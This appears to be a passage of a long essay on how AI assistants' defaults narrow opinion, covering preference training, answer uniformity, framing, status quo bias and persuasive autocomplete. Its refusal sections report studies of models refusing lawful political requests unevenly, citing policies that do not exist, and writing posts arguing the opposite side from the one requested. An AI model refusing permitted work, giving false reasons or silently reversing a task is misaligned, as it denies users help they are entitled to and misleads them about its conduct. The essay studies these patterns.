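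Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the reference model is so lopsided that ratings barely matter. If the reference model never gives an answer, the model trained from it won't either, however much raters approve of that answer. They tested two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reference models nearly always gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, whereas the rewards implied much more even preferences. However, they suspect length explains much of this, since the probability of a text shrinks with every word added. The experiment therefore shows that lopsided reference models are common, but not that the lopsidedness comes from opinions.

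Both groups of researchers propose remedies that would treat the 40% differently. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the best possible model reproduces the raters' proportions. Applying this term to all text made OPT-1.3B produce near-gibberish. A version limited to plausible text worked better, and cut the mismatch between the models' preferences and the raters' (as estimated from the rewards) by 29% for one model and 41% for the other. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of any good answer that the reference model rarely gives, until all good answers are equally likely. They report more variety with no loss of quality. The man would hear "take her in" 40% of the time under the first scheme, and 50% under the second if that answer counts as good.

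Neither scheme would give the man a wider view. He asks once and gets one recommendation, so a model that perfectly matched public opinion would recommend a care home to six sons in ten and the spare room to the other four, more or less by chance. Both opinions would stay in circulation across the country, but the man would hear both only if a single answer included them.

Real answers often set out both options, and leaving this out is the example's main simplification. Raters may prefer such an answer to either recommendation, and the same arithmetic would then make it the near-universal default. A uniform default is therefore not always one-sided, although a balanced answer still has to put one option first.

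The example simplifies in other ways. Companies rarely publish their value of β, they may stop training before the model reaches the optimum, and they add written rules and automatic graders. The figure of 98 to 2 shows the direction of the pressure and how strong it can be, but it doesn't predict what any particular assistant will tell the man.

There is also evidence that most of the narrowing happens before preference training. Between text prediction and rating, developers usually train the network on example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Parikh traced three open models through every stage. In the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of replies that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning, then changed little in the later stages, to 58% and then 57%. In one smaller model, the later stages moved the answers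 slightly away from those of the other models. Part of the early jump comes from the network learning to answer questions at all. The test also used questions such as "Name a tree", on which raters have no disagreement for the later stages to amplify, so ratings could well matter more for the man's question. But anyone who wants to preserve minority answers should look at who writes the example conversations as well as who rates the drafts.

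### From probabilities to the answer on the screen

A trained model gives each possible next word a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how the software chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, the software draws each word in proportion to its probability, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. So at 0, a model that leaned only 60 to 40 towards the care home could recommend it to every man who sent the same message.

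When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, WizardLM-2 went from one of the least conventional models to the most conventional. Its variety had come from random sampling, and its most likely answers were conventional. Of the 105 models, 47 ignored the temperature setting, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, so users can't run this test on many commercial services. Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before replying, had a similar effect. Of 25 models that allow users to turn it off, 22 gave more conventional answers in their ordinary setting than with reasoning off.

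### How uniform the answers are

Parikh collected the census answers between July and early October 2026. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the models' answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer 95% of the tools. When the models were asked only to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Asking a different company's assistant for a second opinion would not have helped much, because the 87 models from major developers were at least as uniform as the whole group.

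People's answers vary more than this. Psychologists have long asked American students to list members of a category, and 31% of students put oak first when listing trees. Across 20 categories that the two exercises share, the top answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students' first responses. The comparison is rough, since the students were writing long lists around 2004 and each model answered the same question eight times. But counting one vote per model in the 14 categories with full human data widened the gap slightly, to 75% against 34%.

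Trees and tools are not matters of opinion, though. The category closest to a moral question, "virtue", was among the least uniform of the 96, with "honesty" taking just 23%. The census is strong evidence that models share a sense of the typical example, but much weaker evidence that they agree on moral questions such as what a son owes his mother.

A study led from Copenhagen comes closer to ordinary use. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 AI systems about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, pornography and the Berlin Wall, using 200 wordings for each. They broke the 1.7 million replies into 70 million separate claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. They measured variety with a statistic from ecology, which estimates how many equally common claims would give the same spread. GPT-5, the most varied system in the study, scored 2,621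 on average. Up to 40 web pages from a Google search on the same topic scored 3,110, which is 18.7% more than GPT-5, and every other system scored lower than GPT-5.

Few people read 40 web pages about anything, so a typical searcher may see less variety than this figure implies. The study also found that variety had grown over three years in nearly every family of models, and that letting a model consult web pages before answering increased it further. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. The growth in variety over time counts against predictions of a steady slide towards a single answer, at least for facts and descriptions.

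A model's default answers may vary little because it lacks alternatives or because it has them but doesn't produce them. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) distinguishes "accessible" diversity, which appears under ordinary prompting, from "latent" diversity, which appears when a researcher keeps asking for new answers and rules out the old ones. Across the ten models tested, a model asked ten times to write about a well-known member of some profession typically chose two to four different people. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, models kept returning Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs.

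Every model produced more names when the researchers asked for alternatives, either in follow-up messages or by requesting several answers at once. In the most extreme case, ordinary prompting revealed only about a hundredth of what persistent probing could recover. However, 22% of further requests yielded no new valid name, and one model, Qwen 2.5, often offered invalid ones. These results are fairly encouraging for the man with the widowed mother, because an assistant can probably give him the case for taking her in if he thinks to ask for it.

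Asking for something different may lead to another shared answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78% of the replies.

Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim that language models give uniform answers, which they called an "Artificial Hivemind". To illustrate it, they had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time, and reported that these fell into just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) seriously challenged this claim. They repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant image and many rarer ones. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses, followed by sculptors, pickpockets, weavers, fires and others. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it was an unrepresentative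 example.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more damaging objection is to how Jiang and colleagues measured convergence. Jiang and colleagues counted two responses as convergent if software gave them a similarity score above 0.8, and compared this with responses to unrelated prompts, which naturally score near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these also scored above 0.8, merely because they answered the same question in a similar style. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still passed the threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt increased variety. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, which leaves open whether one exists.

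This criticism doesn't apply to the one-word census, which counts identical words and needs no similarity score. A river also appears in 80% of the metaphors, so they don't vary much. The dispute is mainly about whether the other 20% provides real alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues make a good case that it does, since a prompt can draw on answers that already appear occasionally.

Default answers may also shape the text that trains later models. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) trained small models on their own output for ten rounds. A single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly, while a group of four that pooled their output did better over the whole period. These models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and the study measured how well they predicted a fixed set of Wikipedia text, not what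 opinions they expressed. Still, if most new articles about ageing parents began as an assistant's draft, the next model could start from a 98 to 2 default.

### Asking the public

Developers have tried to find out more directly what people want. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an assistant, then trained an experimental model on those that won broad agreement. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

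OpenAI's later exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), is closer to pooled rating. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible replies to each of a series of contentious prompts and explained their choices. They neither read nor voted on OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec. Staff and AI models inferred possible rule changes from the rankings, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

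OpenAI estimated that the participants agreed with the Model Spec about 80% of the time. This estimate is indirect, because the company compared the participants' rankings with another AI model's ranking of the same replies. That model's ranking reflected its own interpretation of the Model Spec, and the model had itself been trained on human preference data. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

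OpenAI adopted some proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company revised its guidelines on political content but did not take up proposals on politically tailored material and erotica. The company worried, among other things, that permissive rules could allow mass manipulation, which people judging one reply at a time had little reason to consider. That may be a sound reason to overrule them, but it means the resulting default reflects the company's judgment as well as theirs.

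OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and acknowledged that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone. In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published two versions of the participants' criteria for a good reply to each of 986 prompts. The full version keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including contradictory ones. The core version keeps up to four that are popular and compatible, which can leave out minority views. The researchers warn that it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

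One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, some participants want the answer to stick to economics and leave out moral or religious commentary, some want it to point out patriarchal power, and some want the Islamic background. The core version asks for a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a simple analogy and a mention of gender equality. This is a reasonable compromise, but the participants who wanted only economics or who wanted the religious context did not get what they wanted. A developer who saw only the core version would not know that participants had disagreed.

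Pruning the criteria made almost no difference by the usual measure. Both versions ranked about three-quarters of reply pairs in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking. Both did worse with individuals, matching a given person's preference only a little over 60% of the time. A test of how well a rule predicts the crowd's average will seldom detect the loss of a minority, because the minority has little effect on the average.

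The prompts also offer some support for the hope that raters favour balance. On whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the core version calls for thorough arguments on both sides, so that users can reach their own conclusion. The full version includes a criterion that the answer should take a clear, one-sided stance, which participants on average rated as something to avoid, so in this case the majority's preference keeps a divided question open.

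### Whose majority the default follows

Even when models give uniform answers, those answers may not match majority opinion. The models and the students had the same favourite answer in only five of the 14 categories for which Parikh had full human data. When asked to name a country, 66% of the students named their own, the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers.

The best-known comparison of models' political opinions with the public's is a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which is now old. Xiao and colleagues cite it as finding that models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. Parikh describes the same study as showing that the models' opinions cluster around those of one demographic group, so the opinion they exaggerate may be that group's rather than the national majority's.

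More recent research with opinion polls often tests whether models can predict public opinion, rather than whether their own answers match it. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) examines whether models can reproduce the spread of Americans' answers to polling questions, and *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compares models' estimates of how voters saw the candidates in the 2024 presidential election with exit polls. A model could predict perfectly that 60% of people favour care homes and still recommend that the man take his mother in. Burn-Murdoch's comparison of chatbots with survey respondents is more relevant, and it found that the chatbots lean towards expert opinion. The link between default answers and surveyed majorities is therefore the weakest part of the case that assistants carry majority opinion. Training can produce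 near-unanimity from a divided group, but that group may be raters, writers or experts rather than the public.

The group whose opinion becomes the default may also be foreign. Wright and colleagues compared models' English-language claims about particular countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English version significantly better for five of the eight countries, and the local version significantly better for none. If advice follows the same pattern, a man in a country where most families take in a widowed mother could ask about his own mother and be told that the ordinary view is what people write in English about care homes.

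## How default framings favour what is already accepted

An assistant can set out both options for the man with the widowed mother and still lean towards one through framing, which is the choice of what to treat as normal, put first, stress or leave out.

### One question, two answers

Suppose the man asks again whether his mother should move in with his family or go into a care home. The assistant might reply:

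> Many families reach this point, and a good care home would give your mother professional support and company. Some people prefer to take a parent in. That can work, but you would need to be sure that your marriage, your job and your children could stand the strain. It's worth visiting a few homes before you decide.

Or it might reply:

> Families have always looked after their parents, and living with you would give your mother company and people who know her. Some people prefer an institution. That can work, but you would need to be sure she wouldn't be lonely and the fees wouldn't use up her savings. It's worth having her to stay for a month before you decide.

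Each reply is largely accurate, mentions both options and leaves the decision to him. But he will probably visit homes if he gets the care-home reply, and clear the spare room if he gets the family reply.

Much of the difference comes from the baseline. The care-home reply treats residential care as the usual next step, so taking her in becomes a departure from it. People judge the same thing differently when the baseline changes. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) describes an Irish experiment in which a nationally representative sample rated a town layout designed to put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Participants who were told the layout was planned rated it lower than those who were told it was already in place, and this mattered more than whether they cycled or regularly drove.

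The baseline also determines which option has to be justified. In both replies, the words "you would need to be sure" apply to only one option. The man can't be sure how his marriage will hold up or whether his mother will be lonely, so his uncertainty counts against whichever option has that condition.

The order in which views appear can matter too, although the best evidence comes from search engines. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports an experiment in which people used search results biased towards one side of the question of whether people are born gay or choose to be. The number who took the favoured side rose from 135 before the search to 159 after, an increase of 17.8%. Order may matter less in a short reply from an assistant, because people will read all of it, whereas few reach the bottom of a page of search results.

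Users often choose the labels in their questions, such as "care home" or "institution" for the same building, and the wording of a question can change the advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. They described the same odds either as a gain ("80% chance of success") or as a loss ("20% chance of not succeeding"). The models' recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all the changes were between "uncertain" and a definite answer, most often from "uncertain" to "no" when the question stressed the loss. Reversals between yes and no occurred in only 0.63% of cases. If loaded words have a similar effect, a man who asks about "putting Mum in a home" may get a different answer from one who asks about "residential care".

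Users find it hardest to notice what a reply leaves out. The care-home reply omits the fees, the family reply omits the strain, and both omit the question of what his mother wants. According to The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, researchers found that chatbots discussing climate change stressed the responsibility of governments, played down that of businesses and investors, and largely ignored indigenous and local knowledge. The researchers considered chatbots "a particularly insidious source of bias" because they give a concise answer in a single box, often in an authoritative tone. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* advises public officials to treat anything a chatbot writes as a first draft "that reflects choices you didn't make".

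### Existing plans and new ones

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo measured the effect of the baseline in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer existing conditions over change. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1988 that people favour an option more when it is presented as the current arrangement. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated one of their tests on language models, which had to divide a budget between highways and car safety. All the models leaned towards whichever division was described as current.

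The Waterloo team wrote 7,548 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and public policy, and put each one to at least six of 11 models, for a total of 54,888 prompts. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a pair of the policy dilemmas, which were the controlled part of the study. In one version, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In the other, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

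The 24 basic scenarios combined four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. The researchers ran each scenario with every whole-percentage trade-off from 1 to 100, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. This made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 replies in total. A separate AI model sorted the replies into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

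On average, the chatbots recommended proceeding about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. A staffer who tried a different assistant would therefore probably have seen the same tendency.

The researchers also report that the odds of a model recommending to proceed were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. This figure is easy to misread. For example, DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, writes that models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course than changing. On the averages above, they favoured the existing position only about twice as often as change.

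Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. A 70% chance is 70 to 30, or odds of 2.33, and a 34% chance is 34 to 66, or odds of 0.52. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

$$\frac{0.70/0.30}{0.34/0.66}\approx\frac{2.33}{0.52}\approx 4.5$$

So the two averages alone turn a doubling into an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published 7.5 probably comes from a statistical model that compares each dilemma with its own twin, rather than comparing the overall averages. That usually gives a larger figure when some dilemmas are much easier than others. Suppose half of the dilemmas involve a small cost and half a large one, and that describing a plan as new divides the odds by 7.5 in both halves:

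| Cost of the plan | "Proceed" if it exists | "Proceed" if it is new |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% (odds of 9) | 55% (odds of 1.2) |
| Large | 50% (odds of 1) | 12% (odds of 0.13) |
| Average | 70% | 33% |

These figures are invented, but they show how an odds ratio of 7.5 within each half can go with averages almost identical to those the researchers found. The doubling and the 7.5 describe the same replies, but the percentages are more useful for judging what an assistant is likely to say.

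The study's other topics gave weaker results. ScholarPeer reports that chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, a finding the researchers call tentative. Recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of status quo bias. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) adds that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where sales are very high, than to users in Canada. In both countries, however, chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them.

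### Caution, custom and majority opinion

Some preference for existing plans is sound. A policy already in force has usually survived some scrutiny, people have made arrangements around it, and repealing it takes effort. The staffer mentions none of this, but a sensible human adviser might assume it and answer the two versions differently. Wynes says it might be very good for AI to favour the status quo in other areas, such as proven medical advice. Part of the gap between 70% and 34% may therefore reflect good judgment, but it is hard to say how much.

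Other habits could produce the same gap. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes research in which models facing moral dilemmas endorsed inaction more often than people did, and also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model tends to say no when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether you should stay on it. In the turbine pair, a chatbot that was only biased towards answering "no" would have rejected both the pause and its repeal. Sycophancy could also explain the gap, because a staffer whose government already has the policy may seem to want to hear that it was right.

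Favouring the status quo is also different from favouring the majority. The Waterloo chatbots opposed the turbine pause when it was proposed and defended it once it was in place, whatever the public thought. Assistants with this tendency would defend an unpopular law as readily as a popular one. If dissenters won a reform, the same tendency would help to protect it. The Norwegian result suggests that advice can lag behind what people now do, in which case a default may reflect the opinion of an earlier majority.

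In private life, though, the two often coincide, because what is already in place is usually what most people do. People will ask the woman of 25 why she is entering a convent, but not why she is keeping her job. Dairy farming in the vet's town is both established and popular. A habit of asking only for reasons to change would work against both the woman and the vet. It closely resembles Mill's point about custom, that people seldom think their own rules need reasons.

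There is some direct evidence that models copy what they learn about people's preferences. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested language models that had been shown scientific papers about how people choose between gambles. ChatGPT on its own weighed losses only about 10% more heavily than gains, but models that had read a report of human behaviour shifted towards that behaviour. They shifted about as much whether the report was based on more than 10,000 people or fewer than 50, which suggests they were not treating popularity carefully as evidence. The effect weakened when copying people meant losing money, but it did not disappear. It is less certain whether models pick up a preference for accepted views from their training text in a similar way, though *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) notes a concern that models trained mainly on historical data tend to reproduce dominant perspectives.

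### Views that people help to write

A framing contributes to social tyranny only if it affects people, and experiments on writing provide the clearest evidence that it can. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026 by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in all. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data.

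In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. One group wrote without help. A second used a word processor in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, suggested continuations of about 24 words that they could accept. The researchers had instructed the model to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but saw the model's arguments as a fixed list before writing.

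Afterwards everyone gave an opinion on a scale from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes". *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who had used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone. That average could mean that half of them moved one step, or that one in eight moved from "no" to "yes". The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. The fixed list of the same arguments had a weaker effect.

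The first experiment did not measure what people thought beforehand, so for the second the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for convicted felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 gave some of them suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Those who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the ones the suggestions favoured, while those who wrote alone did not.

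Few participants noticed anything. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". But at least one suggestion does not seem subtle. After a participant typed "In my view", the model continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

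The researchers suspect that people adopt views they have helped to write. Earlier psychological research found that getting people to write in favour of a position can move them towards it. People may change their opinion to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing with their own essay. They may infer what they believe from what they have written, as they would infer someone else's opinion. Or writing may leave one side's arguments fresher in their minds. Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. The comparison with the fixed list supports the researchers' suspicion but does not prove it, because autocomplete also kept showing people the arguments as they wrote, whereas the list appeared only at the start.

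If the researchers are right, an assistant's help with a task may affect opinion more than an open argument would. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Mor Naaman, another member of the team, said of an earlier experiment that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". The vet who asks for a leaflet on housing newborn calves might resist an assistant that told him early separation was acceptable. He is less likely to resist paragraphs that assume it, which he then edits and sends out under his own name. However, a leaflet is different from an opinion essay, and nobody in these experiments was writing a leaflet.

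The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, and both groups shifted as much as people who got no warning. This weakens the idea that users can easily escape a default once they notice it. The woman considering the convent can still change the answer by asking for a spiritual director's view, but merely knowing that the answer she is reading is slanted may protect her very little.

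The main limit of both experiments is that the researchers told the model which side to take. It took that side in suggestion after suggestion, whereas an ordinary assistant's default would usually be milder and less consistent. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Naaman said that deliberate bias in AI products is now "a very plausible scenario". That may be true, but a company or government that deliberately slanted an assistant would be producing propaganda, which is a different worry from a default that nobody meant to slant. The topics also mixed liberal and conservative leanings instead of following majority opinion, so the results show that suggestions can move opinion, but not that they work better when they agree with the majority. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the shifts may have faded within weeks, or they may build up with repeated use.

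Unintended bias could have less effect when it is blatant. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) took stereotyped statements about men and women from Google's autocomplete and asked people how much they agreed with them. When participants did not know the source, they agreed more with unbiased statements than with stereotyped ones, and learning that an AI had written the statements barely changed their judgments. However, participants were reading finished sentences rather than writing their own.

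Design can also make an assistant's influence helpful. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) randomly assigned 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States to make decisions with no AI advice, advice available on a click, advice shown automatically, or advice that encouraged them to reflect. The scenarios tested four familiar errors, including the sunk cost fallacy, in which people stick with a plan because of what they have already put into it. The AI reduced errors in some cases, depending on its design and the type of error.

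Users can take some precautions themselves. Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so he knows the original idea was his. Both habits suit people who already suspect they might disagree with the answer. They are less useful to the vet's neighbours, who ask for a week of menus and wouldn't think to write down any views on milk first.

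## Refusals and moral caveats as signs of disapproval

A slanted reply still gives the user something they can use. An assistant can also refuse to help, or help and comment on the ethics of the request. Both are closer than a slanted reply to what a disapproving neighbour does. Suppose the vet has made up his mind about the calves and asks an assistant for a Facebook post urging people in the town to give up milk.

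### What the vet learns from being turned away

If the assistant refuses, the vet has to write the post himself, which is a small loss unless he finds writing hard. The refusal matters more if a farmer who asks for a post praising milk gets one in ten seconds, because then only one side of the dispute has to do its own writing.

The assistant may also give a reason for refusing, such as a policy against campaigning. A model generates its reasons in the same way as the rest of its text, and the policy it cites may not exist. But the vet will probably take the reason as a report of the rule behind the refusal, as if a bank clerk had given it.

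Even a refusal without a reason suggests to the vet that his request is unacceptable. Assistants decline to help with bombs and forged signatures, so he may conclude that his post is in the same category. He can rarely tell otherwise from the wording. OpenAI's Model Spec gives "I can't help with that" as the right answer to someone who wants to multiply a dangerous pathogen, and as the wrong answer to a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

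A moral caveat hinders the vet less than a refusal, because he still gets his post. But if the assistant adds that many local families depend on dairy farming, he can hear disapproval in the remark even though it is true. Whether the caveat reflects prevailing opinion depends on how the assistant handles the farmer's post. If it adds a reminder about the calves, it is merely being fussy. If it adds nothing, it is treating the vet's view as needing a warning and the farmer's as normal. Refusals can be judged the same way, by checking whether the assistant would also refuse the farmer.

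### Criticism of governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares how models treat similar requests about different governments. The Board is a body of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust. The study included one of Meta's models, but Meta had no role in the research.

In March 2026 the researchers put seven questions to ten models from six companies. Two asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical poem. Three asked for a yes or no on whether a leader or institution was doing a good job, deserved support or gave people good reason to protest. Of the last two, one asked for theoretical justifications of violence against the authorities and the other for a satirical poem depicting or endorsing such violence. They asked each model each question five times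 about each of four targets in ten places, for a total of 14,000 requests, and received 13,524 usable replies.

Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or barely enforce them. The researchers made their requests in English from an Australian internet address, and all the flyers and critical poems would be legal in Australia. The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones.

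The averages hide large differences between models. The study gives these refusal rates for eight of them:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was cautious about everyone, while Claude Sonnet 4 was much more cautious about governments that punish their critics. Asking again would often not have helped, because refusals clustered by leader. If they had been random, a user facing a 34% refusal rate would have had only a 4% chance of three in a row. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump.

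Some of the reasons models gave for refusing were untrue. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's President Erdogan, it said that it couldn't create such material about world leaders, and that this applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". A user who believed this would think the model treated all political figures alike. The Oversight Board found that several models cited rules that, as far as its researchers could tell, did not exist.

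The study could not establish why the models behaved this way. They may have picked up the pattern from their training text or from later training, or companies may have restricted them deliberately. Some refusals mentioned laws against insulting a monarch, but a model's stated reasons are poor evidence of the cause. Law alone does not easily explain the pattern, because Taiwan protects free speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. The models may also respond to how contentious a subject is.

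Concern for the user's safety seems to explain some of the results. Of the 232 replies that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% came with reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 such replies about permissive places. Advice not to protest is sensible for someone in Bangkok but much less useful to someone in Brisbane.

Presumably few Australians would shun a neighbour for criticising the Saudi government, so the study shows that assistants can carry disapproval from countries where the state enforces it into a country where it is legal to disagree. It is weaker evidence that refusals follow majority opinion where the user lives. The researchers tested the underlying models, with the cloud providers' extra safety filters switched off, rather than the apps that most people use. Most of these models now have successors.

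They also defined refusals broadly, counting an answer as a refusal if they had asked for a yes or no and the model set out both sides. Such answers contribute to the 41% refusal rate on questions of opinion, which was the same for permissive and restrictive places.

### Which side gets help

Disputes within a country are a better test of whether refusals favour a majority. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial requests. Topics included transgender athletes in women's sport, reparations for racism in the United States and responsibility for the war in Ukraine. They asked for the arguments behind a view in 24 requests and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40.

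xAI's Grok 4 accepted every request, while Alibaba's Qwen3 accepted only 53%. The researchers had run a similar test on three companies' models in February 2024, so it is possible to see how refusals changed by August and September 2025:

| Company | Arguments refused, 2024 and 2025 | Posts refused, 2024 and 2025 | All requests refused, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0%, 0% | 100%, 42% | 64%, 27% |
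| Google | 30%, 0% | 67%, 15% | 54%, 9% |
| OpenAI | 0%, 0% | 44%, 32% | 29%, 20% |

The earlier test used fewer requests, so some of the change may come from the questions. But companies were also trying to make their models refuse less. Meta, for example, reported that Llama 4 refused under 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for its predecessor.

By 2025 the six American and French models explained the arguments for a view every time, but five of the six refused to write at least some of the Facebook posts. If the pattern holds for milk, the vet could always get an assistant to explain the case against dairy farming, but it would sometimes refuse to help him write a post making that case to the town. Companies have a fair reason to treat posts differently, since someone who asks for them may want thousands, but a rule designed to stop propagandists can also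 discourage a lone dissenter.

The requests covered opposing sides of many disputes, but the totals don't show which side the models refused more often. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University tested this more directly in a companion chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. They had models turn 50 headlines from news sites popular in the United States into 264 questions, then asked four models to argue both "yes" and "no" to each question, once as a direct answer and once as a social media post.

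None of the models refused a request, but some wrote posts arguing the opposite of what the researchers had asked for. When the researchers wanted a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote one arguing "yes" 22% of the time. Reversals in the other direction were rarer, at 11% for GPT-4o and 13% for DeepSeek-V3. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed no more than 6% of posts in either direction.

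The way the researchers generated the questions may account for part of this imbalance. They instructed the models to write questions that took the headline's premise for granted, so arguing "no" could mean denying something widely accepted. When DeepSeek was told to argue that event organisers shouldn't always put safety first, it wrote a post in favour of safety. GPT-4o argued for free speech principles in four of the five posts that should have argued against them. These examples fit the idea that models help the accepted side more, but others aren't evidence either way. For example, when DeepSeek was told to argue that China was destabilising the Middle East, it defended China.

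Greene and Shapiro did not compare the favoured side with opinion polls, and they used only five questions each for several topics. They sorted the posts with GPT-4o, which agreed with human judges 89% of the time, so sorting errors could explain some of the smaller figures. Such errors can't easily explain the 22%, because Greene and Shapiro found few reversals by Gemini and Grok using the same method.

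A post that argues the opposite of what the user asked for contains no open disapproval. The vet would surely notice that his post against milk had come out in favour of it, but a business that generates hundreds of posts automatically might miss such a reversal.

We can also learn little about caveats from these tests. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted an answer as accepted even if it added counterarguments after doing what the user wanted. Refusals could therefore have fallen while caveats became more common.

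### What developers' rules say about moralising

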